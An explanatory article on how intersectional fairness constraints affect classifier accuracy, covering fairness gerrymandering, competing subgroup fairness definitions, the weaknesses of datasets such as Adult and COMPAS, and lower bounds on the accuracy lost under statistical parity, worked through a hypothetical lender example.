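# The accuracy cost of intersectional fairness constraints in machine learning

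## What intersectional fairness asks of a model, and why it might cost accuracy

Intersectional fairness requires machine learning models that make decisions about people to treat groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as Black women or men over 60, comparably, as well as broader groups such as women or Black people. Developers usually expect this requirement to reduce predictive performance, since training has to satisfy it as well as fit the data. Determining whether a loss is unavoidable, and how large it is, takes both mathematical analysis and experiments.

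### Classifiers, errors and subgroups

Most of the research concerns binary classifiers, which take a person's recorded features, such as income, debts and payment history, and output one of two labels, positive (1) or negative (0). In credit scoring, the positive label is usually "good credit", and researchers call it the favourable label because applicants want it.

Comparing a prediction with the true label gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is an applicant whom the classifier rates as good credit and who repays, while a false positive is one rated as good credit who defaults. A true negative is an applicant rated as bad credit who would have defaulted, while a false negative is one rated as bad credit who would have repaid. Accuracy is the share of all cases that are true positives or true negatives. Two other rates matter for fairness. The true-positive rate is the share of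 truly positive people who receive a positive prediction, and the false-positive rate is the share of truly negative people who receive one.

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race, age, religion or disability, that should not be a basis for unequal treatment. An intersectional subgroup is the set of people who share the same values on two or more protected attributes. For example, if sex and race are each recorded with two values, there are four subgroups: white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women.

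The idea comes from antidiscrimination law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) criticised the habit of treating race and sex as separate axes of disadvantage. Her first example is a suit by five Black women against General Motors, which had hired white women but no Black women before 1964. The court allowed them to claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two, and it saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women.

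### Fairness gerrymandering

A classifier can pass a fairness check on each attribute and still fail badly on their combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) named this failure "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to suit one side. The paper illustrates it with a toy example, which *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) retells with two invented races, blue and green.

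Half the population is blue and half green, and each colour is half male and half female. The true label is a coin flip with no connection to either attribute. The classifier gives a positive prediction to every blue man and every green woman, and to nobody else. The shares of people with a positive prediction are then:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
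| Both colours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares blue people with green people, or men with women, finds that the classifier accepts 50% of each group. The auditor has to check each combination of colour and sex to see that it rejects every blue woman and every green man. Because the true label is random, the error rates follow the same pattern. The false-positive rate is 50% for each colour and each sex, but 100% or 0% in every subgroup.

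Such violations can arise without anyone intending them. In their experiments on real data, Kearns and colleagues found similar, if less extreme, violations in models trained with standard methods. The toy case doesn't show how fairness can reduce accuracy, though, because fixing the violation there loses none. Colour and sex carry no information about the label, so if the classifier has nothing else to go on, every possible rule is right half the time, including one that flips a coin for everybody.

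### Three criteria and their subgroup versions

Researchers must define "comparable treatment" before they can impose it or measure its effect on accuracy. The experiments mostly use three definitions. In the notation used here, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction, and A is the group, which is 0 or 1. The vertical bar means "among people with".

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions:

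P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The true label plays no part in it. A lender who approves 40% of men and 40% of women satisfies it, even if the approved men are the creditworthy ones and the approved women are a random draw. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pressed this objection and proposed two alternatives that do look at the true label. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates:

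P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people whose true label is negative, so both true-positive and false-positive rates must match across groups. Kearns and colleagues instead use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false-positive rates, which can mislead a reader who compares their results with others.

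With many subgroups, each of these criteria can be measured by the fairness gap, which is the highest subgroup rate minus the lowest. A gap of zero means the rate is the same in every subgroup. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which the rates of favourable predictions are 50% for white men, 40% for non-white men, 30% for white women and 20% for non-white women. The gap in statistical parity is then 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points.

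Checking one attribute at a time would make the same classifier look fairer. If the four subgroups are equally large, men average 45% and women 25%, a gap of 20 points, while white people average 40% and non-white people 30%, a gap of 10. A broad group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so the gap on a single attribute cannot exceed the largest gap between subgroups. A classifier with equal rates across all subgroups therefore also has equal rates for each attribute, but the reverse does not hold, as the blue and green case shows.

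The calculation for equal opportunity is the same, but uses true-positive rates instead of favourable rates. Equalized odds requires closing two gaps, one in true-positive rates and one in false-positive rates. Chen and colleagues combine them into one number, the average odds difference. They add each subgroup's true-positive and false-positive rates, subtract the lowest sum from the highest, and halve the result. This measure can be zero even when the subgroups' rates differ. For example, a subgroup with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% has the same sum as one with rates of 60% and 40%, although each rate differs by 20 points. Other definitions of subgroup fairness weight a gap by the subgroup's size or compare ratios instead of differences.

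### Why more groups might mean less accuracy

Intersectional fairness may reduce accuracy because protecting more groups adds constraints, which leave fewer models to choose from. The most accurate of the remaining models can at best match the most accurate model in the original set.

Adult, a census dataset used throughout this literature, records two sexes and five racial categories. Equal positive rates require one equation for sex and four for race, so marginal fairness, which checks each attribute separately, requires five. Intersectional fairness compares all ten combinations of sex and race, which requires nine. Splitting age into two bands raises the marginal count to six and the intersectional count to nineteen, and equalized odds doubles all these counts. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,024 possible subgroups. Kearns and colleagues feared that so many constraints might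 force an "untenable tradeoff with error", before testing whether this happened.

An imperfect classifier cannot be fair to every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, one can always define a subgroup as the people it got wrong. Practical definitions of fairness cover only some subgroups, so the choice of subgroups matters a great deal.

The counting argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The constraints may exclude only models that were no more accurate than those that remain, as in the blue and green case. The size also depends on the fairness criterion. When base rates differ, meaning that one group has a higher share of people with a positive true label than another, statistical parity rules out even a perfect classifier, because its predictions would reproduce the difference. Hardt and colleagues argue that the loss from this criterion can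 be substantial. Equalized odds never excludes a perfect classifier, which has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in every group. But real classifiers are imperfect and may predict well for the majority and poorly for others, so equalized odds can still exclude the most accurate model available. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition than equalized odds and typically allows higher accuracy.

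A claim that fairness reduces accuracy, or that it does not, cannot be assessed unless it specifies the fairness criterion, the performance measure, the people affected and the size of any loss. A fairness constraint may affect accuracy differently from a score such as F1, which depends on how well a model finds the positive cases. A small average loss can also include a large loss for a single subgroup.

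### The datasets behind the evidence

Nearly all the measured losses come from a few public datasets. The table draws mainly on *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) and, for the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), on Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Records | Period | Label to predict | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
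| Adult | 48,842 people in the US | 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age |
| COMPAS | 7,214 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida | 2013–2014 | Reoffending within two years | Race, sex |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers at a German bank | 1973–1975 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, age |
| Default | 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan | 2005 | Default on payment | Sex, age, education, marital status |
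| MEPS | 15,830 and 15,675 people in the US | 2015 and 2016 | Healthcare use | Sex, race |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities in the US | 1990–1995 | Violent crime rate | Racial make-up |

The positive label can describe a bad outcome for the person. In the Default data, Chen and colleagues list defaulting as the favourable label, so equal opportunity requires the model to identify the same share of future defaulters in each subgroup.

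These datasets are old, and researchers have criticised them for years. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 articles that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS and 35 that used German Credit. They see merit in all three because the data come from human processes, record protected attributes and have base rates that differ between groups. But they advise scepticism towards any broad real-world claim that rests on these datasets.

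Some of the flaws affect how much accuracy a fairness constraint appears to lose, most clearly the $50,000 income cut-off in Adult. *Retiring Adult* (Ding et al., 2021) traced the data to its census source and found that the cut-off was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly nine in ten people in those two groups therefore have a negative label, and a model can score well on them by predicting that everyone earns less than the cut-off. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate on Black people and 92.7% on women, although models are usually criticised for doing worse on disadvantaged groups. The paper then rebuilt the dataset with other cut-offs and applied three fairness methods. Reaching statistical parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near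 $25,000, close to the median income, than with one near $50,000. A small accuracy loss on Adult may therefore be due in large part to the choice of cut-off.

The true label in the COMPAS data records whether the police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another offence, and arrests depend on where and whom the police patrol. Fabris and colleagues note that a model's accuracy and fairness may therefore differ from what the data show. A fairness constraint that makes a model less accurate at predicting arrests does not necessarily make it less accurate at predicting crime.

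German Credit is nearly unusable for intersectional work because nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from it. The file assigns the same code to single men and to women who are married, divorced or separated. Many studies extract sex from this code anyway, so their "young women" subgroup also includes young single men. The file also leaves out everyone the bank refused a loan.

The other datasets attract less criticism, but they also differ from the decisions they stand in for. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) covers towns and cities rather than individuals, so its subgroups are sets of places with a certain racial make-up. The repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) describes an estimated probability of default as more valuable than a yes-or-no answer, yet fairness experiments normally use the yes-or-no answer.

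Researchers have been slow to change how they use datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that Adult and German Credit were still the most common choices, with 48 and 37 uses. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) ran its experiments on Adult, COMPAS, Default and two years of MEPS, and described them as needing no further cleaning, which is hard to reconcile with the missing values and clerical errors that Fabris and colleagues report in COMPAS. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), most empirical work still tests a method on one dataset at a time.

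Better collections exist. Ding and colleagues offer newer census tasks covering every US state, and found that the same fairness method's effect on accuracy varied greatly from state to state. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) assembled 44 datasets and tested seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. The ranking of the methods changed from one combination to the next, and none was consistently best. An accuracy loss measured on Adult is therefore a poor guide to the loss a bank or hospital would see on its own records.

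## Choosing the groups and the fairness criterion

Researchers use "intersectional fairness" to mean at least five different requirements. Some give a subgroup of a hundred people the same weight as one of five thousand, while others give the smaller subgroup almost no weight. Some compare rates by their difference and others by their ratio, and one does not require equality at all. A model can satisfy one requirement and badly violate another, and the accuracy loss depends on which one it has to meet.

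### Five definitions applied to one lender

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1% are disabled women. Its model estimates each applicant's probability of repayment as either 0.8 or 0.3, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.8.

| Subgroup | Applicants | Approved | Share of approved who repay | Share of refused who would have repaid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled men | 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 80% | 30% | 76% |
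| Non-disabled women | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Disabled men | 900 | 450 (50%) | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Disabled women | 100 | 10 (10%) | 80% | 70% | 35% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5,460 (54.6%) | 80% | 31% | 75.1% |

The fairness gap in approval rates is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. Without the disabled women, who are 1% of the applicants, it would be 10 points. The gap in true-positive rates is wider. The model approves 80% of the non-disabled men who would repay, but only 11% (8 of 71) of the disabled women who would.

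Kearns and colleagues proposed size-weighted subgroup fairness. For statistical parity, every subgroup g in a chosen collection must satisfy

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

Here P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, and γ (gamma) is the tolerance. The version for false-positive rates replaces P(g) with the share of the population that belongs to g and has a negative true label. In the example, the largest value is 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.027, for non-disabled men, who make up half the applicants and do best. The value for disabled women is 0.01 × 0.446, or about 0.004. The value for a subgroup with 1% of the population can never exceed 0.01, so a lender with a tolerance of 0.01 could refuse every disabled woman and still comply. Kearns and colleagues chose the weight because it allowed them to prove that a model's measured fairness on a large enough sample will be close to its fairness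 in the whole population.

Differential fairness gives no weight to size. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, require that for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups s and t,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε

An ε (epsilon) of zero means equal rates. The definition extends the 80% rule in US employment regulations, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.223. At the hypothetical lender, non-disabled men are six times as likely to get a loan as disabled women, so ε is ln 6, or 1.79. If disabled women were left out of the comparison, ε would be 0.22, right at the threshold.

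Dividing rates can give a very different impression from subtracting them. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) divides the lowest subgroup rate by the highest, and applies this measure to a model that predicts who passes the US bar exam. The model's false-negative rate, the share of successful candidates it predicted would fail, was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men. Across combinations of sex and race, it ranged from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for Black men, and it was higher for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%). The ratio of lowest to highest is about 0.04, which suggests a severe disparity, but the difference is only about 6 percentage points. The true-positive rates for the same two subgroups are 99.8% and 93.5%, and their ratio of 0.94 would pass the 80% rule. Differential fairness leaves less room to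 choose whichever rate looks better, because its limit applies to refusals as well as approvals.

Multicalibration concerns scores instead of decisions. A score is calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of v, a share v turn out to be positive, and multicalibration asks for this within every subgroup. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the condition as

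|E[c(x) · (y − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α

where f(x) is the score, y is the true label, α is the tolerance, and c(x) is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The lender's scores are right for the three larger subgroups, but 70% of the disabled women who score 0.3 would repay. The formula averages over everybody with that score, however, and disabled women are 2% of them, so an error of 40 points shrinks to 0.008. Written this way, multicalibration also gives small subgroups little protection unless the tolerance is very tight.

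Worst-group performance is the model's result in the subgroup where it does worst, here an accuracy of 35%. Gohar and Cheng trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that society may be unequal but should make the worst-off as well off as possible. By this standard, a model with accuracies of 90% and 76% in two subgroups is better than one with 75% in both.

| Measure | All four subgroups | Without disabled women |
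|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 50 points | 10 points |
| Largest size-weighted deviation | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| Largest multicalibration error | 0.008 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 35% | 75% |

### How the definition changes the loss

Suppose the lender can change individual decisions. To reduce the gap to 10 points, it needs to approve 40 more disabled women. If it picks them at random from those it refused, 70% will repay, and overall accuracy will rise by about 0.2 points. To reduce the largest size-weighted deviation to 0.01, it has to change at least 340 decisions, and none of them need to involve disabled women. Refusing 340 of the approved non-disabled men at random would be enough, and would lower accuracy by about two points. In this case, the size-weighted definition is worse for accuracy and also nearly overlooks the worst-treated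 subgroup.

The opposite can happen on real data. Foulds and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult and COMPAS with a penalty for violating either differential fairness or the size-weighted definition. The table shows their results with the target set to zero and ε calculated from the models' yes-or-no decisions.

| Penalty | Adult: accuracy | Adult: ε | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
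| None | 83.9% | 2.12 | 70.0% | 0.90 |
| Size-weighted | 83.5% | 1.84 | 69.0% | 0.83 |
| Differential fairness | 81.1% | 1.60 | 68.6% | 0.21 |

On Adult, the penalty for differential fairness lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, seven times the loss from the size-weighted penalty. It left ε at 1.60, which still allows one subgroup's rate to be five times another's, so the model moved towards the fairness target but did not reach it. On COMPAS, the two penalties had similar effects on accuracy but very different effects on ε. A reader told only that intersectional fairness lowered accuracy by about one point on COMPAS could not tell whether the disparities had mostly gone or had hardly changed.

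### How many subgroups there are, and which ones need checking

With p protected attributes that each take two values, there are 2^p subgroups at the finest level. Coarser groups, such as all women or all disabled people, add many more. A group can fix each attribute at either value or leave it unspecified, which gives 3^p − 1 groups, excluding the one that contains everybody. Two attributes produce 4 finest subgroups and 8 groups in total, while ten produce 1,024 and 59,048. In an experiment on the Communities and Crime dataset, Kearns and colleagues went beyond such combinations and protected every group that could be defined by applying a cut-off to a weighted sum of 18 attributes.

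Foulds and colleagues proved that a developer who uses differential fairness only has to check the most specific subgroups. If a model is differentially fair across every combination of sex, race and nationality, it is at least as fair for sex alone, or for sex and race together. The proof uses the same averaging argument that applies to the gap, which is that merging subgroups cannot move the highest and lowest rates further apart.

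Fairness on each attribute separately does not guarantee fairness on their combinations, because averaging across subgroups can hide extremes. The invented lender has an ε of 0.21 for sex and 0.19 for disability, both within the 80% threshold, but 1.79 for the two combined. Foulds and colleagues give a university admissions example in which the disparity also changes direction. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each of two races, but gender B has the higher rate overall, 83% against 78%. The value of ε is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, but 1.51 for the combination. That last figure comes from the rejection rates, which are 31% for one subgroup and 7% for another.

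Size-weighted fairness does not carry over to coarser groups in the same way, because small violations add up. If ten separate subgroups each make up 5% of the population and each have an approval rate 10 points below the overall rate, each contributes 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Together they make up half the population, and their combined value is 0.05, which is above the tolerance. A developer who uses this definition therefore has to list the coarser groups separately.

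### Estimating intersectional unfairness from single attributes

With many attributes, some subgroups have few or no members in the data, so their outcome rates can't be measured directly. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, asked how much one can infer about combinations of attributes from the rates for single attributes. They measure unfairness by the largest log ratio between two subgroups' outcome rates, which is the smallest ε that satisfies differential fairness.

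They found that intersectional unfairness is at most the sum of the unfairness for each attribute if the protected attributes are independent of each other, both in the whole population and among people who receive the same prediction. This holds because independence makes joint probabilities products of single ones, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The blue and green classifier shows why the second condition matters. Colour and sex are independent in that population, but among the people it accepts, everyone blue is a man and everyone green is a woman. Unfairness is zero for colour and sex separately, but infinite for the two combined.

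Real attributes rarely meet these conditions, so Molina and Loiseau also derived a bound that holds for most comparisons instead of all of them. Pick a prediction at random, then pick two people who received it. The log ratio between their subgroups exceeds ε with a probability of at most δ (delta) when

ε = 2√2 · s / √δ + the sum of the single-attribute terms

The quantity s is zero under the independence conditions and grows as the attributes become more dependent on each other. With δ at 0.1, the formula multiplies s by about 9, so an s of just 0.1 adds 0.9 to ε, which is enough to allow one subgroup's rate to be 2.4 times another's.

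Molina and Loiseau tested the approach on 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, using a model that predicted poverty and 12 sets of eight protected attributes. The plain sum of single-attribute terms came reasonably close to the true value on average. The bounds were much too loose, and Molina and Loiseau call them "not very effective". The sum can also be far off in a particular case. For the invented lender, it is 0.40 when the true value is 1.79, partly because disability is much rarer among the women who apply than among the men. Checking single attributes therefore can't replace data on the subgroups themselves.

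### Additive and intersectional disadvantage

Even a correctly measured disparity can have different sources. Disabled women may do badly because the lender disfavours both women and disabled people, or because of something specific to disabled women. In the example, non-disabled women and disabled men each have an approval rate 10 points below that of non-disabled men. If the two effects added up, disabled women would have a rate of 40%. Their actual rate is 10%, so 30 points of their 50-point gap with non-disabled men come from the combination.

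Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether common metrics can distinguish "multiple" disadvantage, where the effects of each attribute add up, from "intersectional" disadvantage, where only the combination has an effect. They generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions, with no bias, bias on one attribute, multiple bias, intersectional bias, or both multiple and intersectional bias. They computed four metrics, including the size-weighted measure and a version of differential fairness. All four were near zero without bias and higher for multiple than for intersectional bias. When they strengthened either kind of bias, the metrics rose in much the same way, so it is not possible to tell from a high value which kind caused it.

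The ranking of the two kinds is weaker evidence than this last result because it depends on the strength chosen for each bias. The paper's intersectional bias also applied only to people with both attributes, which shifts the average for each attribute. The data therefore do not quite match the paper's own definition, which requires both single-attribute effects to be zero. The blue and green classifier does match it, and its gap is 100 points, the largest possible. The metrics can detect purely intersectional disadvantage, but to tell whether a disadvantage is purely intersectional, a developer has to calculate the interaction separately, as in the lender example.

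### Which groups should count

None of these definitions specifies which attributes to combine. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that intersectional groups pose a problem of moral methodology as well as statistics, because they tend to be too small to verify easily that a model treats them fairly. They list properties that a good solution should have. Leaving out every group that is too small to measure would mean deciding who deserves protection by how much data is available.

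Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, presents that objection as half of a dilemma. If a developer protects every possible subgroup, the splitting stops only at single individuals, where nothing specific to women of colour remains. Thirty two-valued attributes give more than a billion subgroups, most of them empty. If the developer stops earlier and keeps only "statistically meaningful" subgroups, the choice is arbitrary in the same way as checking race and sex separately. A group may also be small in the data because of the oppression that fairness is meant to address. Some groups do not appear at all, such as non-binary people in a system that records only "male" and "female".

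One reply is to use the attributes that the law protects. Kong accepts that this would stop the splitting, but points out that it leaves out people the law does not yet protect. The law long left out sexual orientation and gender identity, for example. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a broader rule, which counts groups that are socially salient, as theories of discrimination use the term, and that plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. This helps with one of Kong's puzzles, in which a hiring model prefers Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The location of a university is not normally a socially salient division, so the rule gives a reason not to protect graduates of one coast. People can still disagree about what is salient, and Kong regards that disagreement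 as political.

Molina and Loiseau give a different reason for leaving some people out. They question whether a decision-maker should give up predictive performance to guarantee fairness for subgroups it will almost never encounter, and suggest that it might directly compensate the few people affected. Their "probable" fairness applies this view by allowing a fraction δ of comparisons to exceed the limit. The invented lender would pass with an ε of 0.23 and a δ of 0.05, even if it treats disabled women unfairly, because only about 2% of the comparisons are between a disabled woman and someone from another subgroup.

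Kong's argument shows that statistics alone cannot select the groups, but some selections are still less arbitrary than others. A developer can give reasons for including disability and excluding the location of a university. Those reasons are more credible if the developer states them before measuring any accuracy loss, because a developer who has seen the loss can easily make it look smaller by dropping a subgroup that adds to it.

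### What speaks for each definition

The gap is the easiest measure to explain, and it protects a subgroup whatever its size, but a handful of people can determine its value. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard metrics often flag what is essentially noise in small intersectional groups. Kong also objects to equal rates as a goal. If a philosophy department admits a third of 30 white male applicants and a third of 3 Black female applicants, it has achieved parity, but Black women remain as scarce as before.

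Size-weighted fairness suits a developer who needs statistical guarantees or cares most about the total number of people affected. Foulds and colleagues accept it as legitimate and broadly utilitarian, but argue that it fails the minorities intersectionality is supposed to protect.

Differential fairness has the closest link to the 80% rule. It limits one subgroup's expected benefit to at most e^ε times another's, whatever value people place on the outcomes. Critics object that a model can meet this limit by treating the best-off subgroup worse. The limit can also rule out a perfect classifier, as statistical parity can. Perfect predictions for the invented lender would reproduce repayment rates of between 55% and 71%, giving an ε of 0.44, about twice the 80% threshold. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that such differences often result from structural disadvantage, so high accuracy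 on the recorded labels need not be the main goal. They also offer a milder measure for those who disagree, which subtracts the ε already present in the data. The lender's excess is 1.79 − 0.44 = 1.35, so its model is far more unequal than the repayment records.

Multicalibration never conflicts with perfect prediction, and it is useful when several people use the same score for different decisions. Foulds and colleagues consider such measures suitable where the harm comes from wrong predictions, as in face recognition, but too weak where the aim is to correct unequal outcomes. Worst-group performance makes sense when nobody benefits from holding back the subgroups that a model already serves well. It does not limit the remaining differences between subgroups, so a developer who is also legally required to keep selection rates close together needs a second measure.

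## Working out the smallest loss the constraint can cause

When a fairness constraint lowers accuracy, part of the loss may be unavoidable, because no classifier that meets the constraint could predict as well as the best one that ignores it. The rest comes from a method that fails to find the best fair classifier. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, call the unavoidable part the inherent trade-off:

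inherent loss = lowest possible error with the constraint − lowest possible error without it

Both terms depend on the population, the features and the fairness criterion, but not on the training algorithm. The inherent loss is never negative, because a constraint only removes options. Measured loss compares two trained models, so it can be negative if the unconstrained model is far from the best possible. For example, the invented lender could become both fairer and more accurate by approving more disabled women.

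### Why the best fair classifier uses a threshold for each subgroup

Suppose a developer knew each person's true probability p of having a positive label, given the features. Accepting the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing is a mistake with probability p. The most accurate rule based on those features therefore accepts everyone whose p is above 0.5. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold changes, but the same new threshold applies to everyone.

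Statistical parity requires every subgroup to have the same acceptance rate. Accepting the people with the highest p in each subgroup meets that rate with the fewest mistakes. The last person accepted will have a different p in each subgroup, so the thresholds differ. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal for statistical parity and for equal false-positive rates. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived similar rules for approximate fairness on one yes-or-no attribute. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extended them to intersectional subgroups, with one threshold for each. Other criteria can be exceptions. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022)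 found that when positive predictions must be correct equally often in each group, the best rule sometimes accepts people below a cut-off instead of above it.

In a small example, two equally large groups have p spread evenly, between 0.2 and 1 in the first and between 0 and 0.8 in the second. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 62.5% of the first group and 37.5% of the second, with an accuracy of 71.25%. Thresholds of 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second accept half of each and lower accuracy to 70%. This removes a 25-point gap in acceptance rates but lowers accuracy by only 1.25 points, because the only decisions that change are for people with p between 0.4 and 0.6. Refusing someone with a p of 0.55 raises the chance of a mistake only from 45% to 55%.

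Closing only half the gap would lower accuracy by about 0.3 points, a quarter of the full loss. Menon and Williamson proved that the Pareto frontier generally has this shape when the fairness measure is a difference between rates, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Their proof does not cover ratios, such as the 80% rule. They also showed that a fairness constraint does not lower accuracy if the best unconstrained classifier already meets it.

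Yang and colleagues' formula implies that, under statistical parity, the subgroup thresholds average 0.5 when weighted by size. A very small subgroup's threshold can therefore move far while the others barely change, which limits the effect on overall accuracy.

Using a separate threshold for each subgroup requires knowing which subgroup a person belongs to, and a law or company policy may forbid using that information in a decision. In that case, the best rule sets each person's threshold based on how likely someone with their features is to belong to each subgroup. The loss is at least as large as it would be if the rule could use subgroup membership, and it can be larger because the developer will sometimes guess the subgroup wrongly.

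Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss for bail decisions, using COMPAS data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. They retrained a risk model without race as an input and chose thresholds that detained 30% of defendants. A single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equalizing those rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Equalizing false-positive rates raised violent crime by an estimated 7%. These figures measure harm by new arrests rather than lost accuracy, and they compare two racial groups rather than intersectional subgroups. Still, they show that a loss can matter greatly even when most of the changed decisions are close calls.

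### A lower bound from base rates

A developer can calculate a limit on accuracy under statistical parity without training a model. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that, under this constraint, two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

Let b₁ and b₂ be the two base rates and q the rate of positive predictions, which parity makes equal in both groups. If 50% of a group is truly positive and only 30% receive a positive prediction, at least 20% of the group must be wrongly refused. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and q. Adding the two groups gives

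error₁ + error₂ ≥ |b₁ − q| + |b₂ − q| ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

The last step holds because the distance from b₁ to b₂ through q is at least the direct distance, |b₁ − b₂|. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. If the developer allows the positive rates to differ by up to γ, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates falls to |b₁ − b₂| − γ by the same reasoning.

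With many subgroups, the bound is highest for the two with the highest and lowest base rates. Splitting broad groups into finer ones can never narrow the difference between those rates, just as it can never narrow the fairness gap. If the rates are 50% and 20%, the two subgroups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one must be 15% or higher.

The bound is a minimum for the sum of the two subgroups' error rates, which includes errors the model made before the constraint. In the example with two thresholds, the base rates are 60% and 40%, so the error rates must total at least 20 points. They totalled 57.5 points before the constraint and 60 points after it, an increase of 2.5 points. The bound also gives both subgroups equal weight, regardless of their size. Among the invented lender's applicants, 71% of disabled women would repay, compared with 55% of non-disabled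 women, so under parity their error rates must total at least 16 points. But disabled women are only 1% of the applicants, so even a very high error rate among them would barely change overall accuracy.

Xian and colleagues give the exact inherent loss for any number of groups. For a perfect predictor, which knows every true label, it is

smallest loss = the minimum over q of Σ wₛ × |bₛ − q|

where wₛ is the subgroup's share of the population. The best q is the median base rate, weighted by subgroup size. For the lender, it is 60%, the base rate of non-disabled men, and the loss is about 2.6 points. Disabled women account for only 0.1 of those points.

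When prediction is imperfect, |bₛ − q| is replaced by the lowest error the developer can reach in the subgroup while accepting a share q of its members. Xian and colleagues calculate this error with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a distribution must be moved to turn it into another. Here, the developer moves each person's probability to a decision of 0 or 1, and the distance moved is the chance that the decision is wrong.

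Parity can lower accuracy even when subgroups have equal base rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a 40% chance of repaying, while half the people in an equally large second group have a 70% chance and the others a 10% chance. Both base rates are 40%, but the most accurate rule accepts nobody in the first group and only the people with a 70% chance in the second. Parity lowers overall accuracy by at least 5 percentage points.

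### When intersectional parity costs more than parity on each attribute

Whether intersectional parity adds to the loss depends on how the base rates are arranged. Suppose a perfect predictor is applied to four equally large subgroups, formed by two sexes and two races, A and B. The base rates are 50% for men of race A, 40% for men of race B, 30% for women of race A and 20% for women of race B.

The average base rate is 45% for men and 25% for women, and parity by sex alone requires the same prediction rate for both. Any common rate between the two lowers accuracy by 10 points. For intersectional parity, a common rate of 35% requires changing the predictions of 15%, 5%, 5% and 15% of the four subgroups. The average is again 10%, so requiring parity across all four subgroups lowers accuracy no more than requiring it by sex alone.

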